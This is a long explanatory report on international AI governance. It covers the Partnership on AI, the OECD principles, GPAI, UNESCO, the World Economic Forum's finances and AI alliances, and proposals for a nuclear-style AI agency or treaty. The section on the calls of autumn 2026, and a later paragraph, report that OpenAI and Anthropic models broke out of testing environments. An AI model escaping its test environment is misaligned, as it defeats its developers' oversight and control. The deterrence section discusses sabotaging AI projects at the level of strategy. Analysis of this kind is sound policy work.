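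Companies and other organisations can apply to join Partnership on AI, and its board decides whether to admit them. The partnership's *Transparency and Governance* sets out several protections against corporate control. Companies and non-profits have equal numbers of directors, companies cannot earmark their main contributions for particular projects, and directors approve the overall strategy but not the findings of individual projects, which staff and partners draft. These rules make it hard for a company to buy a particular conclusion, but a company can still leave and withdraw its funding. Companies provided 53% of revenue in 2025, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

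The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role was shrinking, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult campaigners systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools that enable mass surveillance, which a body with such divided members was unlikely to endorse.

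The letter gives no example of a company ignoring advice, and the disagreement over bans alone might have been enough to cause the split. Two other rights groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-expression group Article 19, were still listed as partners in 2025. But Access Now's complaint about influence is serious, because the main reason for a campaign group to join was to change how companies behaved.

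By 2026, much of the Partnership on AI's work was publishing guidance and checking who followed it. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 AI developers and similar organisations disclose about the effects of their models. The report found that the public now learns more about how people use AI but still cannot tell how common harms and serious incidents are. The Partnership has no power to make developers disclose this information.

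### The OECD Principles

Governments kept much more control at the OECD. In May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to set up an expert group on AI, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD lists 55 members, of whom, by our count, 33 came from national delegations or the European Commission, four from the OECD's business committee and two from its trade union committee. Most of the rest were invited experts, including people from DeepMind, OpenAI, Harvard and MIT. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part without being OECD members, but China, India and the African countries had no delegations.

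The experts proposed what the principles should cover, and government delegates settled the text. The OECD's Council, made up of ambassadors from member countries and the European Commission, makes the final decision, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). Member governments also fund the organisation. In May 2019 all 36 members and six other countries adopted the principles, as AIhub reported in *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

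Under the five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Five recommendations for governments include funding research and training workers. None of this is legally binding, though Cuatrecasas' *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), a law firm's note, describes it as a political commitment.

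The Principles have still had some legal effect. The G20 group of large economies, which includes China, drew on them in June 2019. The OECD revised the text in May 2024, and EU lawmakers based the AI Act's definition of an "AI system" closely on the OECD's. The definition helps determine which products a law covers, and sharing one makes it easier for a company to follow the rules of several countries.

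### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to put such principles into practice. Its 15 founding members included the United States, India and the EU. Only governments that supported the OECD Principles could join. Experts from universities, companies and civil society wrote reports and ran projects. Centres in Montreal and Paris, funded largely with Canadian and French public money, supported their work. The OECD housed the secretariat, and member governments made the main decisions.

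The arrangement lasted four years. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) concludes that the Partnership struggled to find a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission. The Partnership also overlapped with the OECD, which had its own network of AI experts and many of the same member governments.

In June 2024 the Partnership's executive council approved a merger plan drafted by its secretariat and sent it to ministers for approval (GPAI, 2024). Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi a week later. The combined body kept the Global Partnership name and started with 44 countries. Under the terms in the OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), members of both organisations have equal standing. New countries can join only by consensus, so existing members can veto the wider membership that the merger was supposed to encourage.

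### UNESCO's Recommendation

As a UN agency, UNESCO could reach countries that these smaller groups left out. In 2020 its director-general appointed 24 experts to write a first draft of a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Government delegates negotiated changes to the draft in 2021, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation that November. Companies and campaigners could comment but had no vote. Member states' contributions pay for most of UNESCO's regular work.

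UNESCO's text goes further than the OECD's in places. It says governments should assess the ethical impact of AI systems and that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. China, which has one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, joined the consensus. Governments may have found this language easier to accept because UNESCO cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it.

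The United States had left UNESCO in 2018 and did not take part in the vote. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO has helped dozens of governments check whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI. That help may prove more useful than the text in countries with few AI specialists.

### What was settled by 2022

By the end of 2022 most governments had endorsed at least one list of AI principles. The lists contained largely the same principles: fairness, safety, transparency, respect for human rights, and accountability for harm caused by AI. The World Economic Forum's early AI projects had added practical guidance on similar principles.

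Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it recommends men more often than equally qualified women. Under the OECD Principles, the tool should be fair. But the Principles set no test for how large a gap counts as unfair, and they don't require the company to measure or disclose the gap. If the company found the problem and kept selling the tool, the OECD could not fine it or order a recall. An applicant would have to rely on national discrimination law, where it existed, and would probably struggle to get the data needed to prove a case.

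When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, none of these coalitions had agreed on a safety test for general-purpose models or had the power to require one.

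## The World Economic Forum as a convener, 2010–2026

The World Economic Forum wanted companies to share in global decision-making well before it took up AI. Klaus Schwab, a German-born academic, founded it in 1971 with a meeting of business executives in Davos, Switzerland, according to CBS News' *What to know about this week's annual World Economic Forum meeting*. Ministers, heads of UN agencies, scientists and campaigners now attend too.

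### The Global Redesign report

In 2009 the Forum began an 18-month project called the Global Redesign Initiative. IISD, a sustainable development institute, traces it to the weak international response to the financial crisis. Schwab ran it with two senior colleagues, including Mark Malloch-Brown, a former UN deputy secretary-general. Around 700 experts took part, and their proposals filled about 600 pages of the Forum's *Everybody's Business* (2010).

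The central idea was that work on a problem should not wait until almost 200 governments agree on it. Coalitions of willing and able governments, companies and civil society groups would start work, and the UN would share the job with them. In AI, for example, a dozen governments and the largest developers might agree on a test for dangerous models and start using it while the UN was still debating a definition. That would be much faster, but countries outside the coalition would face a finished standard they had no part in writing.

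Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, became the report's most persistent critic. In the Transnational Institute's *State of Power 2016*, he describes the proposal as a "partial replacement for intergovernmental decision-making". The Carnegie Council commentary *WEF Proposes a Public-Private United "Nations"* makes a similar charge. The Forum described its aims more mildly, as making institutions more strategic and inclusive. Both descriptions fit the proposal, because a coalition can include many more kinds of participant than the UN but far fewer countries.

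### The 2019 agreement with the UN

In June 2019 Guterres and Schwab agreed on a formal partnership between the UN and the Forum to speed up work on the UN's development goals for 2030. It covered financing, climate change, health, education, gender equality and digital cooperation, including standards for digital governance. It did not give the Forum a vote in any UN body. The Forum would invite the Secretary-General to speak at Davos and the heads of UN agencies to its regional meetings, and UN country offices would look for ways to work with the Forum's local hubs.

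More than 400 civil society organisations and 40 international networks wrote to Guterres asking him to end the agreement. They argued that it gave large corporations preferential access to the UN, and that some of those corporations had helped cause the problems the UN was trying to solve. Governments had not voted on the agreement in the General Assembly.

Guterres did not cancel the UN's partnership agreement with the Forum, and he defended it as a practical way to advance the Sustainable Development Goals. Governments had called for public-private partnerships when they adopted the goals in 2015, and the UN could not come close to paying for them alone.

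Governments still voted on the UN's own AI bodies, so the fear of a corporate takeover of the UN looks exaggerated in the case of AI. The complaint about access is stronger. Even without a vote, companies can benefit from regular invitations, which let the Forum's partners hear about UN plans early and meet the officials who will carry them out.

### Who pays for the Forum

The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) breaks down its income for the year to June 2025:

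| Income | Million Swiss francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership and membership fees | 286.7 | 61% |
| Participation fees | 39.6 | 8% |
| Restricted funds, mostly for particular projects | 61.1 | 13% |
| Other | 81.0 | 17% |
| Total | 468.5 | |

*Inside Davos' pricey power club* (Lake, 2026) reports that company fees start at around $75,000 a year and reach $758,000 for "strategic partners". The fee lets a company send a few executives to Davos, but each also needs a badge, which cost up to $35,000 in 2025. A company on the cheapest package could therefore spend about $110,000 to send one person, before flights or a hotel. In 2011, basic membership and one ticket cost $71,000, according to *What's the price tag to be a Davos Man?* (Taipei Times, 2011). Politicians, academics and campaigners generally attend free, but only if the Forum invites them.

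Companies that pay more get closer to officials. Lake lists places on panels, closed-door roundtables and small discussions with ministers among the benefits. On its *Strategic Partner Associate* page, the World Economic Forum offers one tier of partners "privileged access" to its networks and experts and a part in shaping agendas. Some companies also pay for sponsorship. In 2026, Microsoft and McKinsey were among those paying up to $1 million each towards a venue for US government officials in Davos.

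Even the top annual fee is well under 1% of the Forum's revenue, so the Forum could lose almost any single partner without much financial harm, but it depends on the goodwill of large companies in general. This dependence probably influences its choice of subjects more than it influences any particular finding. A working group can criticise one developer's safety record, but a campaign for strict liability across the whole industry would be much more out of character for the Forum.

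Companies also have a majority on the board. After the interim chair resigned in August 2025, 27 trustees remained. Going by the job titles in that year's report, 16 held posts at companies or investment firms, five led international bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and none held a post at a trade union or campaign group.

### How the meetings and centres work

Forum staff set the programme and the guest list at Davos, and participants do not vote. The public can watch many sessions online, and the livestreams from January 2026 drew 32 million views, according to the World Economic Forum's *Stakeholder metrics and disclosures*. Outsiders learn much less about the private meetings, which are the main attraction for many executives. Companies also run a large programme of their own in the surrounding hotels. In 2025 the Forum raised the price of a badge for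 executives' entourages from 100 to 1,000 francs, partly to get a larger share of that business, according to The Irish Times' *Davos entourages will face 10-fold price increase next year* (2024).

The best-known academic study of these methods is *Discreet Power* (2018) by the Swedish researchers Christina Garsten and Adrienne Sörbom, who interviewed people around the Forum and observed its events. They call the Forum's method "discretionary governance". The Forum has no mandate to carry out its ideas, so it brings selected people together with some privacy and hopes they will take an idea home and act on it. On this account, the Forum is a broker between business and politics, and its position is fragile because it always needs others to act.

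This account is more convincing than either the Forum's publicity or the idea that Davos secretly runs the world. It is also hard to test, and both the Forum and its critics have reasons to credit Davos. If a minister hears a proposal in a private meeting and a similar rule appears two years later, the minister may have got the idea from that meeting, a civil servant or a rival government.

Working groups continue between the annual meetings. Forum staff recruit members, hold calls and workshops, and publish a report, often with a consulting firm. The Forum also has a network of technology centres, called Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution after its term for the changes that AI and other new technologies are bringing. The first opened in San Francisco in 2017. Companies and governments lent it staff as "fellows", who drafted guidance on a technology and looked for a government willing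 to try the guidance.

Governments and local partners then set up affiliated centres in their own countries. By June 2025 the network had 22 members, and new centres had opened that year in cities including Berlin, Kyiv, Medellín and Riyadh. Unlike the Davos meeting, a national centre gives the Forum a local office whose staff can work with a ministry for months. It also gives the host government a say in which of the Forum's ideas to pursue.

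### Successive AI bodies

The Forum has set up new AI groups before outsiders could judge the previous ones. In 2019 it created a Global AI Council to steer its work, whose members included Uber's chief executive and Microsoft's Brad Smith. In January 2021 it launched the Global AI Action Alliance, mainly to support and publicise existing work on AI ethics. More than 100 organisations joined at the start. VentureBeat reported that a charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, funded the alliance with $500,000. The alliance's steering committee included IBM's chief executive, the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, who led the International Trade Union Confederation.

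ChatGPT prompted the Forum to do more work on AI. In April 2023 it held a summit at the Presidio in San Francisco on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Participants drew up 30 recommendations, including making AI-generated content traceable and telling people when they are dealing with a machine. In June the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance to continue the work.

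Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM welcomed the new alliance in the launch announcement by the World Economic Forum (2023), and some of their statements closely matched their business interests. Meta was giving away its models for others to build on, and Nick Clegg of Meta said that companies should develop AI openly and "not just behind-closed-doors in Silicon Valley". IBM, which sells AI advice, looked forward to contributing its expertise.

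### Inside the alliance

The alliance began with three workstreams: safe systems and technologies, applications and transformation, and governance and regulation. Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, describes in *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence* what each workstream discussed at a meeting of 118 people in May 2024.

The safety group worked on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It sorted them by function, physical or virtual form, and degree of autonomy, and discussed protections such as audits after the fact. The applications group focused mostly on how businesses should reorganise around AI, and ended by stressing that industry needs to govern itself.

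The governance group looked at gaps in existing law and at who should be held responsible for harm. It also proposed a Global AI Governance Sandbox, where governments and companies could try out rules before adopting them more widely. This was probably the most ambitious idea of the three, since it would have tested rules in use. The World Economic Forum's published timeline for the alliance, which runs to June 2026, consists almost entirely of reports and meetings and does not list the launch of such a sandbox.

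Consulting firms have a large part in those reports. IBM's consulting arm and Accenture supplied research and staff as "knowledge partners" for the first three papers, from January 2024. IBM worked on the papers about safety and business use, and Accenture on the one about governance. Forum employees and consultants wrote the papers together, with comments from alliance members.

Both firms earn money by helping clients adopt AI and comply with rules about it, so they have little reason to ask whether a client should not build a system at all. Accenture, which helped write the papers, was also represented on the Forum's board of trustees in 2025 by its chief executive, Julie Sweet. These interests do not make the papers wrong, and the safety paper's main proposal is sensible. It divides responsibility among those who create, adapt or use a model, and calls for checks at each stage, starting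 as early as possible.

The alliance has grown from about 350 members in mid-2024 to 603 in 2026. The Forum's descriptions of it give these totals without dividing them by sector or region, so the steering committee is easier to analyse. According to the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners*, its members advise on the alliance's outputs and review them. Of the 15 people on it:

| Sector | Seats | Who they are |
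|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | Google (two seats), Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, IBM, Salesforce, Qualcomm, Bain, DeepLearning.AI |
| Governments | 3 | Ministers from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates |
| Universities | 2 | Professors at Oxford and Tsinghua |
| Civil society | 0 | |

All ten company seats belong to American firms. The ministers and professors make the committee look more international, but no member comes from Latin America or the EU, which has the most extensive AI law. The trade union seat that existed in 2021 has not been replaced. Three of the 15 members have a direct link to the Forum's 2025 board. The Rwandan minister and Bain's Orit Gadiesh were trustees, and the third works for Salesforce, whose chief executive was also a trustee.

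The full alliance includes civil society groups, and the steering committee may not control much because it only gives advice. But its members review reports before publication, and two-thirds of them work for companies that the reports might advise governments to regulate.

The alliance's work has also shifted towards business. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum* records that by 2025 it had added work on transforming industries and on regional competitiveness. It then dropped "governance" from its name and became the AI Global Alliance. The last report on its timeline with "governance" in the title dates from November 2025. One later report covers the authorisation of AI agents, so the alliance has not stopped working on safety. But its new reports offer less to governments seeking help with regulation than to companies seeking help with deployment.

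### One toolkit that reached a government

The Forum's clearest success in AI policy came before the alliance. In 2019 its San Francisco centre and British officials began writing guidelines for public bodies that buy AI systems. In June 2020 Britain published its own version, and the Forum released a longer toolkit, *AI Procurement in a Box*.

The British guidelines tell officials to check their data before inviting bids, to describe the problem they want solved without specifying a product, and to avoid systems that nobody can explain or that tie them to one supplier. For example, hospital managers who want software to predict missed appointments would first check whether their records under-represent some patients. They would then ask bidders how the system reaches its predictions, and make sure the contract lets them change supplier.

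This counts as adoption because a government issued the guidance under its own name, but it is weaker evidence of persuasion because British officials had helped write the text and already wanted something like it. The Forum mostly provided people, a deadline and a way to pass the result on. Its Brazilian centre later tried the toolkit with the São Paulo metro and a large public hospital, which is how the network of centres is supposed to work.

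It is less certain whether the guidelines led anyone to buy better software. Departments could ignore them without penalty. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed the guidance on AI available to local councils and found that the various documents did not together give a clear account of how to buy AI in the public interest.

### Davos in 2026 and 2027

The 2026 meeting, from 19 to 23 January, brought almost 3,000 people from 130 countries to Davos. They included a record 400 senior political leaders and nearly 830 chief executives and chairs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting 2026* (2026). Few other events could bring together so many heads of government and AI executives.

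The meeting mainly produced reports and plans on AI. The World Economic Forum announced five more Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and published a study of how leading organisations use AI effectively. The alliance released papers on business adoption of AI and on how countries should invest in it. None of these committed developers to safety testing or governments to adopting rules.

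People also used the meeting to air their disagreements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer in Davos that selling advanced AI chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes such chips and wanted to sell them to China, was also due to attend. The Forum could give both men an audience, but only governments could decide whether to license the sales.

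The next meeting runs from 18 to 22 January 2027 under the theme "Deliberate Conversations on the Future". McKinsey's *What is Davos?* lists technology as one of five broad topics, alongside people, growth, planet and geoeconomics. Swissinfo's *WEF sends invitation to Trump for Davos annual meeting* (2026) reported in October that the Forum had invited President Trump again.

Larry Fink and André Hoffmann, the Forum's interim co-chairs, are due to preside. Fink runs BlackRock, an investment company with large interests in AI data centres, and Hoffmann is vice-chairman of the drug company Roche. They took over in August 2025, four months after Schwab abruptly resigned, and the Forum has since changed its chief executive as well. This much turnover could have badly damaged an organisation that relies on personal relationships and a reputation for impartiality.

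Participation in the Forum has not fallen so far. The record political attendance in 2026 came at the first Davos without Schwab in charge, and the number of partners rose by 5% to 973 in the year to June, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). Executives and ministers seem to come mainly to meet one another, which they can do whoever is in charge.

The Forum is reviewing its governance, and Hoffmann wants a stronger board now that the founder has gone, according to Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026). On 4 December the trustees voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank. The bank's ethics committee must still assess the appointment, according to ABC News' *World Economic Forum offers Lagarde its top job* (2026). Lagarde would start in the second half of March, according to Xinhua's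 *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026), too late to have much say over the January programme.

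## Proposals for a nuclear-style AI agency, 2023–2026

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Their proposed international body would have power over what AI companies build. The World Economic Forum, which launched its AI alliance a month later, has never had such power.

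In June 2023 Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that the UN's aviation and climate bodies were also possible models. Over the next three years researchers worked out several designs in detail, but governments adopted none of them.

### An inspectorate for the largest projects

Under OpenAI's plan, any project above a certain level of capability or compute would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, order audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a model. Tracking chips and electricity use would help it find projects to inspect. Companies would start by adopting some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. Each country would still decide what an AI system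 may say.

This agency would be able to hold back a product, which would give it more power than its model, the IAEA, whose inspectors cannot order an unsafe reactor to close. It would be closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946.

Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. OpenAI's leaders put the AI of 2023, including their own products, below it, arguing that those products carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies. This view was defensible, but it meant that OpenAI was asking for strict regulation only of products it did not yet sell.

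Quartz responded by pointing to the IAEA's troubles. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors, and in 2019 its director-general said budget cuts and easier access to nuclear technology made it hard to keep up with inspections. An AI inspectorate would probably also struggle to hire, because the people best able to examine a frontier model can earn far more building one.

### Certifying countries and limiting their trade

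*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and regulators met an agreed minimum, so it would never need to inspect a company itself. Two of the 12 co-authors worked at Microsoft, though the report does not represent the views of the co-authors' employers.

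Certified countries would enforce the rules through trade. They would refuse goods that uncertified countries had made using AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. If a country with a large car industry declined to regulate its AI developers, and its carmakers used a local model to design parts, certified countries would stop buying its cars. The government would then have to choose between regulating AI and losing those export markets.

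A government might certify itself and then quietly keep trading with countries outside the system. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that failed to apply the trade limits would lose its certificate, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them, as is usually the case.

The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a car door whether an uncertified model helped design it, and by 2026 AI has gone into so many products that the ban would cover either almost everything or only the cases officials chose to pursue. The threat of a ban also works best against small and medium-sized economies, because few countries could afford to stop trading with the United States or China, which have the most important AI companies. Trager and colleagues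 would accept starting with a small group of countries, but a group that did not include both the United States and China would leave out much of frontier AI development.

### A joint laboratory

OpenAI's leaders also suggested that major governments could set up one project that many existing AI efforts would join. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together.

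Proposals for a nuclear-style AI agency include two very different kinds of laboratory. The first is for safety research. It would give scientists from many countries the compute and model access that universities lack, and companies could continue their work as before. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, includes a project of this kind. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes much further and proposes a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

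An exclusive laboratory has the same problem with location as the Atomic Development Authority. If it had a single site, the host country could seize everything. If it had several, each would hold a model that a spy or a member government could copy undetected. A safety laboratory would avoid most of these risks, but it would not slow anyone's AI development.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

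*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a plan that is not centred on an agency. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their plan borrows from nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

In their version, a state that saw a rival nearing decisive superiority in AI would sabotage the project. It might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, end with strikes on data centres or their power supply. Because each government would expect this, none would make an open bid for dominance. The three call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think something like it already exists, since data centres are large and hard to defend. They would strengthen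 it by having governments agree in advance which steps count as escalation, and by building data centres away from cities. They also want governments to keep chips and stolen models away from terrorists and rogue states.

Sabotage is attractive mainly because it needs no treaty. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody can miss, while sabotage would follow a guess about how far a rival's researchers had got. A government could guess too late to deter anything, or guess too early and bomb a harmless data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Supporters can reply that the attacker need only delay a project, and that a cyberattack is much less likely than a missile to start a war. That is probably true of the early steps, though a rival could respond to them by hiding its work.

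### A treaty to halt the most advanced work

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban superintelligence until researchers could show how to build it safely, which might take decades. An executive council, initially with only the United States and China as members, would run the treaty.

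The limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty's ceiling would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

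Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would pass the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but take about four years to reach the banned level, so someone with a small hidden cluster could cheat only in a minor way.

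That calculation holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² after a little over four years, and the 16 chips could train it in two weeks without being monitored. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Members would punish violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

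Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, that the treaty would give up the American lead, and that governments could misuse the monitoring. They still favor the treaty because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. Someone who accepts that figure can still doubt that two rival governments would police a research ban for decades without cheating.

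Other proposals would pause development only if the danger grew. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty, with audits above a compute threshold and a power to pause development if the risks proved unacceptable. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, an essay favouring such a treaty, notes that many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If the pause came too late, governments would have to control the use of a dangerous model as well as the training of new ones. The case for a conditional treaty therefore depends on tests that can give warning in time.

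### The calls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 politicians and officials took up the subject again, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that some of their models had broken out of testing environments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also resigned with a warning about extinction. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote in an open letter on 14 September that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). Dario Amodei had just proposed a three-stage plan to slow development, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

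Two days after Türk's letter, Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates to succeed Guterres, told the news agency AFP that governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reported that A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga nominated, also wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement. She acknowledged that a paralysed Security Council was a problem but did not commit to changing which countries hold a veto. She did not specify in the interview which part of the nuclear system she had in mind. Export rules, inspections and superpower treaties would each produce a very different AI policy, and the NPT allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons.

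Robinson and Üzümcü published their appeal, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), the next day. It cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments had managed before. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Robinson had called for binding, globally agreed rules. On 21 September The Elders, a group of former leaders to which she belongs, asked the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio joined Robinson and other Elders in signing a declaration that gave the UN "an essential role" in AI safety, a much looser demand than an inspectorate.

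Guterres now asks for a "framework", which could lead to an agency or to something much weaker. On 24 November he told the Security Council that countries should agree on minimum standards for frontier AI and common ways to test it, and work towards a multilateral system of risk management with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants the framework within a year, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will come under his successor.

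### Chips, dual use and private owners

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, the scarce material the 1946 plan relied on. They are expensive and specialised, only a few companies can make them, and frontier training takes thousands of them. American export controls already take advantage of these constraints.

The comparison with plutonium fails once a model has been trained. Each new bomb needs more plutonium, but a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did. Inspectors also know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They reply that controls need not reach every copy of today's models if they can stop the training of a more dangerous one. This is a good reply as long as frontier training stays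 expensive.

Nuclear plants and AI models can both serve civilian and military purposes, but a bomb-maker also needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which inspectors can look for. The same AI model can summarise medical records and pick targets without any physical change. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that Guterres complained in July 2026 about chips designed for civilian use turning up on the battlefield.

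Trager and colleagues would regulate civilian AI first and leave military arms control for later, because they expect arms control to take longer and the most serious risks to appear first in the private sector. Their definition of civilian excludes anything built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, so a government could remove its best laboratory from the system by placing it under the defence ministry. The NPT has a similar gap for submarine reactors. Few countries have had a reason to use that gap, but both AI powers would have a reason to use this one.

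Ownership is a real but smaller difference between nuclear technology and AI. In 1946 the American government owned the bomb, the plants and the secrets, so it could have handed them over. The most advanced AI belongs mostly to private companies, which have trade secrets and shareholders, and their governments may not know exactly what they have built. But private firms also own many nuclear power stations, and the IAEA inspects them because their governments have agreed to it and made the owners comply. Certifying countries would rely on governments even more, leaving each company to its own national regulator and keeping foreign inspectors away from its secrets. Other governments would have to trust that regulator, though, and it might go easy on a company that its government considers a strategic asset.

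### Visible harm, fast spread and the race to be first

UN delegates in 1946 had seen pictures of Hiroshima. AI has not caused a comparable disaster, and experts disagree about whether it will. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. A government has trouble justifying intrusive inspections to voters when the risk is this disputed.

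The nuclear record suggests that the absence of an AI catastrophe matters less than it seems. The American plan for international control of atomic energy failed within a year and a half of the bombing of Hiroshima, while the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon exploded, helped produce the Moscow–Washington hotline and the first test ban treaty. A serious enough near miss might lead to similar agreements on AI. The escapes of AI systems from testing environments in 2026 led to speeches and open letters, but so far to no negotiations on an agency.

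Many sceptics object mainly that AI spreads too fast. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely for this reason. The technology has huge numbers of users and can be built into many other systems, and developers keep their most advanced work secret. He called verification practically impossible. The number of countries with nuclear weapons took more than fifty years to reach about eight, whereas a developer can take an afternoon to publish a capable AI model that anyone can download and nobody can recall.

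Kozyulin is right about models that are already public. No agency could count the copies, and trying to do so by treaty would require something close to the global surveillance regime that OpenAI warned about in 2023. His objection is weaker against limits on new frontier training, because only a few organisations can afford such training. But better algorithms make those limits easier to evade each year. Delay is therefore more harmful with AI than it was with uranium, which never became easier to enrich at anything like that rate.

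The advantage of being first may be the hardest problem for a nuclear-style AI agency. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but could not turn that monopoly into lasting control, and the Soviet Union gained most of the protection of a nuclear arsenal despite coming second. A country with the best AI, by contrast, might use it to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. Leaders who believe this would see equal limits as giving up a chance at permanent superiority while trusting a rival not to pursue it in secret.

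A similar fear helped sink the Baruch Plan, along with the trade-off between inspection and secrecy that Zaidi and Dafoe stress. Scher and colleagues answer that the first country to build superintelligence would gain nothing because it would lose control of the system. This will not persuade a government that expects to keep control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang avoid this disagreement by arguing that the threat of sabotage makes racing unattractive whether or not the winner could control what it built.

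### Two leaders and everyone else

The United States and China are far ahead in AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons, and two governments can bargain more easily than twenty. The gap between them is also narrower than the American–Soviet gap in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. This might make an agreement easier, since the main American–Soviet limits on missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause.

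The same estimate shows why an agreement between only the two countries would not be enough. If both stopped, developers elsewhere would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years, whereas most countries would have needed decades to match a superpower's nuclear arsenal. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else. That seems plausible for smaller economies that depend on imported chips, but India or the EU might well refuse rules they had no part in writing.

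Some AI proposals offer other countries benefits similar to the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to computing facilities for permitted uses. Trager and colleagues would have an international organisation share safe AI technology and monitor companies for governments that could not do it themselves.

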